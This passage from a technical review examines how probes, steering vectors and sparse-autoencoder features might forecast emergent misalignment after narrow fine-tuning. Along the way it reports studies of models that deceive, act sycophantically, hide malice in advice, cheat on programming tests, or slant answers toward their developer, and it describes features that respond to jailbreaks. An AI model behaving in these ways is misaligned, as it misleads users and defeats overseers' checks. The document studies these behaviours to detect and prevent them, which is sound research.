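− sum of [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ|w|²

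The last term penalises large weights, and the trained w is the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every example, so it may separate the groups better.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains when the two disagree. Suppose a moral property lies along m = (1, 0) and a task feature lies along f = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Each activation is either m or −m, plus −2f, 0 or 2f, with all six combinations equally common. The task feature varies in the same way in the m and −m groups, so it cancels out of the difference of means, which is (2, 0) and points along m.

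This direction is still a poor classifier. A "wrong" text with −2f has a projection on m of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, which puts it on the "right" side. The direction misclassifies a third of all texts in this way. Logistic regression with little or no penalty turns towards (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to f. Every text then scores 0.8 or −0.8 and falls on the correct side.

For value associations, this choice can decide the result. The cosine between the moral direction and the task feature is 0.6 by the difference of means and 0 by logistic regression, for the same model and the same texts. Marks and Tegmark show that with unlimited data and an equal spread in both groups, the two directions are related by

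w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each group. The two methods agree if that variation is the same in every direction.

Neither method can remove an irrelevant property, such as gloomy wording, that differs between the groups. The usual fix is to match the texts in pairs, so that whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out.

The difference of means often works better than logistic regression for steering. Marks and Tegmark derived directions from true and false statements about cities, then added them to LLaMA-2 models' activations on false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13,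 although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the property best in new kinds of text, and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data caused this, because their sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the last word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference.

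### The persona vector recipe

A persona vector is a difference of means computed from a model's own answers. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, restate a recipe that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, and apply it to values such as those in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models:

1. The model writes a set of prompts for the value. For each prompt it writes one answer that supports the value and one that opposes it.
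2. The researchers run the model on both sets of answers and average the activations in each set, separately at every layer.
3. At each layer they subtract the opposing mean from the supporting mean, which gives one candidate vector per layer.
4. They steer the model with each candidate on held-out questions similar to the original prompts, and keep the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

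The last step includes a causal check that an ordinary classifier lacks. But it picks the layer with the highest of many noisy scores, so that score will tend to overstate how well the layer's vector steers. Testing the vector on questions that weren't used to choose the layer would give a fairer estimate.

The best layer for steering a property may also be a poor layer for reading it. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, steering towards high-stakes awareness and sycophancy worked best around layers 6 to 10, while probes detected the two properties best at layers 20 and 19. This could matter for forecasts that project training data onto persona vectors, since projection is a reading task.

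The recipe also requires a model that will write both answers, which makes it hardest to apply to some of the most dangerous traits. Liu and colleagues excluded values such as not helping to build weapons, because a model would refuse to act out the opposite. The "opposing" answers would then be refusals, and the vector would measure refusal instead of the trait.

### Control tasks and held-out data

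A probe can be accurate without revealing much about the model. If it is flexible enough, it can use the activations merely to identify each word and learn the right label for that word from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags were arbitrary, a probe could only memorise them. They defined

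selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task may therefore reflect its greater ability to memorise, which favours linear probes. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points, so measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best.

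Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks wrongly attribute all success on random labels to the probe and none to the representations.

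Probes for morality are often trained on very few examples, so they can easily memorise them. If each activation holds 2,048 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate 64 texts perfectly, even with random labels. Only accuracy on texts outside the training set is informative. Randomly splitting the texts into training and test sets gives a weak test, because both sets share the same style and topics.

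Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of the behaviour above a random counterexample (0.5 is chance). Three of their five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. The highest score on role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie was 0.706.

Marks and Tegmark describe how a probe trained to detect truth might learn word association instead. True statements like "The city of Beijing is in China" pair closely associated words. When the statements are negated, as in "The city of Beijing is not in China", the false ones pair closely associated words. Training on both kinds of statement makes the probe less likely to rely on association. Similarly, training a moral probe on kind acts described in grim words and cruel acts described in cheerful ones could make it less likely to rely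 on tone.

### Steering and ablation as checks

A probe that passes these tests shows that a property can be read from the activations, but steering or ablation is needed to test whether the model uses that direction to produce its answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632, well above what chance would produce, did not change behaviour, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a statistically significant probe score is not enough to conclude that the model uses the direction.

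The effect of steering also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the model read a transcript and judged whether the situation was high-stakes. On real conversations, steering moved this judgement by 1.34 times the usual gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts. When the steered model wrote replies, their average score for high-stakes behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 10. A single judge model gave these scores, and nobody checked them against human ratings. Even so, steering along a direction can change how a model classifies a text far more than how it acts, which matters for predicting spillover because spillover is a change in action.

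Successful steering doesn't prove that the direction's label is correct either. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. As a truth probe, this direction performed worse than chance on some datasets. But adding it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false statements had an effect of 0.70, nearly as large as the effect of the direction derived from the city statements.

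### One moral direction or several

A single moral direction would make spillover easier to measure, because researchers could compare every training task with the same vector. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether one direction is enough. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral judgement into concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The paper examines three open OLMo base models from the research institute Ai2, which have 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters and no assistant training.

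For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was a neutral match in length, grammar and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to distinguish moral from neutral sentences and tested it on the other eight. Every foundation's probe reached 100% test accuracy at some layer, although with 16 test sentences a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

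The study's main result is that the six directions are distinct but share a positive component. In the smallest model, their mean cosine was 0.22 to 0.27 at every layer, far above the typical 0.02 for random directions of that size and far below 1. At one representative layer, the cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority.

Part of that component could be the difference between loaded and neutral text. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for properties such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Their mean cosine with one another was 0.013. This figure does not measure how moral directions relate to grammatical or economic value. When the non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences for comparison, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral probes. An association test for insecure code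 could produce a false positive in the same way if its moral and task directions shared a set of comparison texts.

The size of the shared component can be worked out from the cosines. If k directions of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, the share of each direction's squared length that lies along their common average is

[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

With k = 6 and c = 0.26, this is 2.3 / 6, or about 0.38. The other 62% is specific to the foundation. If training did nothing except move this model one unit along the fairness direction, the model would also move about 0.26 units along the care direction. A single moral probe could detect the shared part of such a shift, but it could not distinguish a model that had become unfair from one that had become disloyal.

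Results from moral dilemmas suggest that even six directions leave much out. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to recognise dilemmas between two foundations, such as care and authority. On average, the directions for those two foundations accounted for 9.1% of a dilemma direction, compared with 3.9% for unrelated pairs. Much of the rest may reflect the dilemmas' narrative style.

These numbers depend on the method and the texts. At the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.22 with trained probes and 0.41 with the difference of means. Reblitz-Richardson also derived a second set of directions from published moral vignettes, five per foundation. In the 7.3-billion-parameter model, the two versions of each foundation had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations within the original dataset had a mean cosine of 0.41 by the same method. Two directions for care from different datasets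 can thus be less alike than directions for care and fairness from a single dataset, although five vignettes give a noisy estimate and a shared neutral baseline probably raised the 0.41.

The shared component may also partly reflect emotion rather than morality, because descriptions of wrongdoing tend to be emotionally charged and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two. Steering and ablation had some of the expected effects, but Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with the effects of random directions. When the component formed is more informative about the explanation of spillover. The mean cosine rose from 0.06 in an untrained model to 0.34 after 5,000 steps of initial training, so the shared component was present long before any fine-tuning on a narrow task.

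### A preference direction across characters

Labelled sentences show how a model represents moral content. A direction for what the model favours requires different data. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered models two tasks at a time and recorded which one they chose to complete. From these choices they computed a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, a number that is higher if the model tends to choose that task over others. A linear probe then predicted the utility from the activation x at the end of the request:

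predicted utility = w · x + b

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. Probes on a separate text-encoding model, which captures what a task is about, predicted the utilities less well.

In Gemma, steering almost entirely controlled which task the model chose. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to 0.99 at the most positive, while random directions had no effect. Steering had much less effect in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there. The largest change at a comparable strength was 0.06, and much stronger steering did little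 more. However, the Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts and may respond less to steering.

Ablating the preference direction in Gemma, however, left the model's choice the same in 98 to 99% of pairs. The direction can therefore steer choices that don't depend on it, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. Oddly, ablating random directions changed more choices, with agreement as low as 75%. The random directions matched the preference direction in length, but ablating them may have removed more of the activations' normal variation, which would make them a poor control.

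Gilg and colleagues then prompted Gemma to play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a man who enjoys cruelty. The cruel character's utilities correlated with the default assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that only tracked the assistant's preferences would have failed to predict the cruel character's. The assistant's probe, applied to activations from the cruel character, predicted that character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. Across all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another's activations, the probes predicted utilities better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would explain.

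The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas". The revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers between personas, which fits the results better. When a probe trained on one of the six characters was applied to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the new character's preferences, but at 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on.

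The probes for different characters had a mean cosine of only 0.09, even though they transferred. This is possible because cosine ignores how activations vary. The correlation between the scores from two probes w and v is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and suppose that the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 across texts. The cosine is 0, but the probes' scores correlate at 0.8. A low cosine between a task direction and a moral direction therefore does not rule out a value association, and researchers should also compare the two scores on the same texts.

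The assistant's direction also steered every character's choices, but it did not make the assistant cruel. On open questions, steering raised the cruel character's average rating for evil from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default assistant stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. The direction seems to represent what the current character favours rather than a fixed set of values. Training that moved a model along this direction would not necessarily change its character, so forecasting a change in character would need a separate persona direction.

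Evidence about characters created by fine-tuning is mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the original model predicted the preferences of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own preferences did. For a misaligned model trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's utilities at 0.25, compared with −0.14 for the original model's utilities.

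Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to play a sadist, partly on the kind of bad medical and financial advice that causes emergent misalignment. The default assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05. If fine-tuning commonly has this effect, a probe built beforehand could stop working when a developer needs it. However, the successful transfers between prompted characters were in Gemma, so the failure might come from using Qwen rather than from fine-tuning. Prompting the original Qwen model to play the same sadist would help separate these explanations.

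## Moral, grammatical and economic value in the same model

The proposed explanation of spillover requires a link between morality and something nonmoral, but Reblitz-Richardson compared moral directions only with one another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) looked for links between moral value and both grammatical and economic value. A kidney donation is morally good, a well-formed sentence is grammatically good, and a yacht is worth a lot of money. People seldom confuse these, but the word "good" can apply to all three, and Cho and colleagues suspected that language models mix them up, a confusion they call value entanglement. Their February 2026 preprint covers seven chat models, and a later revision extends the ratings to about 30.

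### Separating morality from grammar and price

The first set of sentences describes 17 actions, of which seven are good, three neutral and seven bad. Each action appears in four versions, with no grammatical errors, one error, two or three, and four or more. This gives 68 sentences in which good and bad actions have the same range of errors. For example, the least grammatical version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes".

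Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The grammatically correct kidney sentence averaged 9.05 for morality and 8.88 for grammar, while its least grammatical version averaged 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.05, so people could judge the grammar without being influenced by the morality of the act.

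The second set adds a background object to each of the same 17 actions and varies its price across four levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. Cho and colleagues used retail prices instead of human ratings, so they can show that a model's estimates depart from real prices, but not that people would estimate more accurately from the same sentences.

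Each action is also always paired with the same kind of object. For example, the kidney donation always appears with watches, and the sale of fake cancer medicine with wall clocks. This would be a problem if the good acts had more expensive objects, but they don't seem to. GPT-4o mini's moral ratings correlate at 0.98 with human ratings and at −0.03 with the logarithm of the price.

A more serious limitation is that the 68 sentences describe only 17 different acts. The statistical tests treat the four versions of each act, such as the kidney donation, as separate evidence about the effect of morality, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

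### How moral content changes the ratings

The models rated the same sentences in random batches of ten. The table gives correlations from the February preprint. A model that kept the kinds of value separate would have correlations near 0 in the two morality columns.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human morality ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and human morality ratings | Price ratings and log price |
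|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.04 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult." It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water, which contains a grammatical error as printed in the paper.

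The distortion ran in one direction, as neither grammar nor price had much effect on the models' moral ratings. Those ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.91 or higher, and with grammar at 0.06 or lower. This asymmetry might come from the sentences rather than the models, because the acts range from donating a kidney to a mass attack, while the objects are deliberately irrelevant. Testing milder acts with more prominent objects would help show which explanation is right.

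Qwen's price ratings followed morality much more closely than price. The model could roughly price the objects on their own, where its ratings correlated with price at 0.78, but the correlation fell to 0.24 when the objects appeared in stories. Moral interference may not explain the whole fall, because GPT-4o mini's price ratings were unrelated to morality and still correlated with price at only 0.48. Objects may be harder to price in the middle of a story.

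In the preprint, the open models seemed to mix different kinds of value more than the newer closed ones did, though not on every task. Mistral's grammar and moral ratings were no more correlated than people's, but morality did affect its price ratings. Among the closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of just 0.07, while GPT-3.5 mixed the two strongly.

The revision makes the contrast between open and closed models less convincing. Its test statistics imply that the moral level of the act explained about 79% of the variation in price ratings by the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, after setting aside variation due to other factors. The figure was about 45% for the closed model GPT-5.4 Nano. It was below 1% for the closed model GPT-5.4 and for the open models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.5. A model's general ability may therefore matter more than whether its weights are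 public.

A model's values can still affect its factual answers even if it scores well on these ratings. *Value Leakage* found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the company was OpenAI. It also found that models' preferences for morally good outcomes influenced their answers to practical questions.

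### Directions for grammar and price

Cho and colleagues next looked for the same confusion inside the models. They could not read the activations of closed models, so they used separate embedding models from OpenAI and Google instead. They built each direction by subtracting the embeddings of one set of adjectives from those of another, such as "unethical" from "ethical". In OpenAI's embedding model, the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, while a control direction for physical movement correlated with each at only 0.04.

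However, the grammatical direction measured grammar poorly. Sentences' positions along it correlated with human morality ratings at 0.68 and with human grammar ratings at 0.14. The adjectives used to define it included "well written" and "poorly written", which express approval or disapproval as well as describing grammar. The result may reflect those adjectives more than how the model represents grammatical errors.

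Cho and colleagues studied three open models. For each kind of value, they computed a difference of means from the last-token activations for 48 contrasting pairs. The grammar pairs were close matches, such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". The economic pairs contrasted objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. The moral pairs differed in much more than morality. For example, one contrasted smuggling water into a war zone with detonating a nuclear device in an ocean trench.

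They then projected the 68 sentences onto these directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical projections peaked at 0.75 in layer 21 of 28. The projections also showed the asymmetry. The moral projections varied with the morality of the act but not significantly with the errors, while the grammatical projections varied with both.

### Why the choice of layer matters

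Picking the layer with the highest correlation tends to overstate the link, as it does when choosing a layer for a persona vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, other layers would also have supported different conclusions. The preprint reports F statistics, which compare variation between groups of sentences with variation within each group. A value near 1 means no detectable effect.

| Layer | Effect of morality on grammatical projections (F) | Effect of errors on grammatical projections (F) | What a researcher using only this layer would conclude |
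|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 7.4 | The direction measures grammar alone |
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.7 | The direction measures morality alone |
| 19 | 37.9 | 38.2 | Both matter about equally |
| 21 | 84.7 | 18.2 | Both matter, morality more |

Even the asymmetry disappears at layer 10, where grammatical errors affected the moral projections (F = 8.4) more than morality did (F = 5.2).

Economic value is harder to interpret because its correlation with moral value changes sign between layers. In Qwen, the moral and economic projections correlated at 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. From early to middle layers, the correlation fell from 0.25 to −0.47 in Gemma-2 and from 0.33 to −0.56 in Mistral. The negative correlations are stronger than the positive ones, yet Qwen rated objects as more valuable when they appeared beside good acts, the opposite of what one would predict from layer 17 alone.

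Some of the economic directions may not measure price. At the revision's chosen layers for Qwen 3 8B and 14B, neither the price level nor the morality of the act significantly affected the economic projections. The revision's appendix is inconsistent about grammar. For Gemma-2 at layer 20, one table shows a clear effect of errors on the grammatical projections (F = 46.1) and another shows no clear effect (F = 0.7), so it is unclear whether the direction registers grammar.

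A safer procedure would choose the layer without looking at the correlation between grammar and morality. The researcher would first find the layer where the grammatical direction best separates new grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, then measure its correlation with morality there. Reporting the results for every layer would also show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of layer.

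Despite these problems, the morality of the act significantly affected the grammatical projections at the selected layer in all nine open models tested in the revision. The reverse effect was less common, but grammatical errors affected the moral projections in Gemma-2, Mistral-Small and Qwen 3 8B.

### Removing the moral direction

These correlations do not show that moral information interferes with grammar ratings, so Cho and colleagues changed the activations and asked for new ratings. With a moral direction v of length 1, they replaced each activation x at one layer with

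x′ = x − α(v · x)v

Setting α to 1 removes the moral component, and setting α to 2 reverses its sign. For example, if v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) when α is 1 and (−3, 4) when α is 2. Cho and colleagues call setting α to 2 "double ablation" and used it for most of their results because its effects were more consistent.

The method was first checked on an independent set of 464 moral scenarios. Ablation in Qwen's middle layers lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. The same intervention made its grammar ratings more accurate. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, still below the 0.78 for objects on their own. Gemma-2 and Mistral showed similar patterns.

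A simple example shows why removing information can make a rating more accurate. Suppose a grammar rating equals G + M, where G is the sentence's grammatical quality and M is its moral quality, and the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The rating then correlates with G at 1/√2, or about 0.71, and removing M raises the correlation to 1.

If the direction contains all of M, reversing the moral component should not help, because the rating becomes G − M and its correlation with G is again 0.71. If the direction contains only half of M, removal leaves G + 0.5M, with a correlation of 0.89, and reversal leaves G alone. In Qwen, both removal and reversal improved the grammar ratings, so the direction probably contains only part of the moral information that affects them. The moral ratings also support this, since a correlation of 0.68 remained after ablation.

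Cho and colleagues also had the models rate the sizes of animals, to check that the intervention had not changed all ratings. They counted a change as significant only if it exceeded the change on this control task. Ablating the grammatical direction made grammar ratings worse, so the improvement was not a general effect of ablation. It also made moral ratings more accurate at some layers, which suggests that the interference is not entirely one-way. Ablating the economic direction had no consistent effect on price ratings, perhaps because they were already so inaccurate.

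### Rarity, model size and instruction tuning

Rarity offers a rival explanation for the grammar results. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and grammatical errors raise it. If the sentences about bad acts are also more surprising, a model that treats surprise as a sign of bad grammar will mark them down without any moral judgement. The standard control is a partial correlation, which removes the part of a link that a third variable can explain. For morality M, grammar ratings G and perplexity P, it is

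(r_MG − r_MP × r_GP) / √[(1 − r_MP²)(1 − r_GP²)]

where each r is the correlation between two of the variables. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral and grammar ratings correlate at 0.46. Surprise could explain all of this only if r_MP × r_GP were also 0.46, for example if both were −0.68. That would be a strong relationship with morality in sentences written to vary grammar separately. Surprise is also a less natural explanation for the price ratings, since there is no obvious reason for an unusual crime to make a nearby clock seem cheap.

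The rarity of the acts described could still have affected the ablation test. The bad acts used to build the moral direction include releasing a swarm of nanobots that consumes a city's synthetic materials, while the good ones include hiding a hunted child. The direction may therefore partly represent how bizarre an act is, and controlling for the perplexity of the 68 test sentences would not correct that.

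Within model families, morality seems to affect the grammatical projections less in larger models. In the revision, the F statistic for this effect falls from 40.9 in Qwen 3 8B to 12.2 in the 14B model and 10.4 in the 32B, and from 39.9 in Gemma 3 4B to 32.3 in the 12B model and 6.1 in the 27B. These figures come from different layers, so the trend is only suggestive. OLMo 3.1 32B's price ratings show that size alone does not prevent entanglement.

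Cho and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. They used only projections for this comparison because base models are poor at giving ratings. Moral value correlated significantly with both grammatical and economic value in base and instruction-tuned models, so the links can form before instruction tuning.

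Instruction tuning sometimes changed these correlations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations at layers 16 to 19 were statistically indistinguishable between the base and instruction-tuned versions. In Mistral, they differed by 1.07 for grammar at layer 21 and by 1.31 for price at layer 18. Two correlations can differ by more than 1 only if one is positive and the other negative, so in both cases the sign had changed. A forecast based on Mistral's base model could therefore have predicted the wrong direction of association for the instruction-tuned model that people use.

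### From entangled values to emergent misalignment

Cho and colleagues suggest that this overlap between kinds of value may help explain emergent misalignment, but they did not fine-tune any models. Their study therefore supports only the first of the hypothesis's four claims, that value associations exist before narrow training. The ablations show that moral information affects ratings, but they do not show what training would change.

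The support for the first claim is also indirect, because bad grammar and low prices are not the flaws that usually cause emergent misalignment. The ratings also mostly show moral content affecting judgements of grammar and price, whereas emergent misalignment would require a non-moral flaw to affect moral conduct.

The 0.75 in Qwen is a correlation between two sets of projections, not the cosine between two directions. As with the preference probes, the correlation can be high even when the cosine is 0, so it cannot replace the cosine in the toy calculation of spillover.

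A comparison with Betley and colleagues' results gives no sign that entanglement predicts spillover. Cho and colleagues found strong entanglement in GPT-3.5 and almost none in GPT-4o mini, but training on insecure code had little or no effect on either model. This comparison cannot refute the hypothesis, because it covers only two models and the entanglement involved grammar while the training involved code security. Still, a general entanglement score would have shown a much larger difference between the models than their behaviour after training did.

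A direct test would be to fine-tune several models on harmless but ungrammatical answers. If entanglement drives spillover, Qwen2.5-7B should become more misaligned than Mistral-Small-24B, whose grammar ratings depended less on morality. Comparing these models with controls trained on the same answers in correct grammar would show how much of the change came from the errors. Cho and colleagues list testing the connection between value geometry and misaligned behaviour as future work, and do not appear to have published such a test since.

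Others have begun to study the missing training step. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, uses the mathematics of training to explain why strengthening one feature should also strengthen nearby harmful features, with a larger effect the more similar they are, and tests this in several models. A forum post, *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms*, describes a way to create or remove links between traits. The method freezes a small set of added weights that produces a trait, then trains the rest of the model with those weights in place. According to the post, removing the link behind emergent misalignment made models less likely to become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. However, the post defines links by how traits occur together in behaviour, so its result does not show that the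 angles between directions would have predicted the change.

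## Persona features found by comparing models before and after training

To test whether narrow training moves a model along a linked direction, researchers must compare the model before and after training. They could compare along a direction chosen in advance, such as a persona vector, but they would find only the changes they had thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders let them search thousands or millions of directions at once.

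### How a sparse autoencoder divides up an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations without any labels. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, called features, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, and fᵢ measures how active feature i is on the current token. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all f values at zero. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, of which only 64 can be active on any one token. Because the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from so few features, many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm or a type of character.

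The features come without names, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active, or have another model read them, and write a description. That description can be wrong. As with probes, only an intervention can show whether a feature affects the model's output (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026).

To compare two models, Vetter and colleagues run both on the same prompts and average each feature's activity, first over the tokens of a prompt and then over all prompts. If Zᵢ is this average for feature i, its shift is

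Δᵢ = Zᵢ in the misaligned model − Zᵢ in the benign model

Researchers can compare a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with either the original model or a benign model, fine-tuned on sound answers in the same field. Suppose medical training of either kind raises a feature for drug names from 0.1 to 0.9, while only the harmful training raises a feature for sarcasm, from 0.2 to 0.6. The drug feature then shows the larger difference between the harmful model and the original, 0.8 compared with 0.4 for sarcasm. Only the sarcasm feature differs between the harmful and benign models, again by 0.4.

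The subtraction does not show which model changed. If training on sound medical advice lowered sarcasm from 0.2 to 0 and training on harmful advice left it at 0.2, the shift would be 0.2 even though the harmful training had not changed sarcasm. The method can also find only features already in the autoencoder's list, so it could miss a new direction created by fine-tuning.

### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

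The best-known use of this method is in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained other copies on correct answers.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared each fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4o on 44 prompts and ranked features by their average increase in activity across nine misaligned models. It then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

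The feature with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest rise. In ordinary text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that assign the model a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one active on satirical bad advice.

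Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of steering with a single feature. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Steering with a satire feature did increase falsehoods.

The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study, even when Wang and colleagues measured it on a single prompt. They had found the feature by studying many of the same misaligned models, which weakens this evidence, though less so because they report that one such model would have been enough to find it. The comparison was also easy, because the misaligned models showed plain signs of misalignment and the aligned ones showed almost none.

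When models were trained on a mix of good and bad examples, the feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main evaluation but became more deceptive on other evaluations.

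With human-written training data, however, GPT-4o began after a few steps to give answers that were often incoherent and sometimes misaligned, while the toxic persona feature's activation hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, because the misalignment fell below 1% when they excluded models that had become too incoherent. Even so, a developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature would have had no warning of these answers.

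Training also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most and found several that realigned the misaligned models when reactivated. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing part of the assistant's character as well as gaining part of another.

### The same search in four open models

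GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders cannot check the OpenAI results directly. Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models, using autoencoders that other groups had released. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and trained a benign counterpart for each field. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, based on 240 answers per model, compared with at most 0.42% for the benign models.

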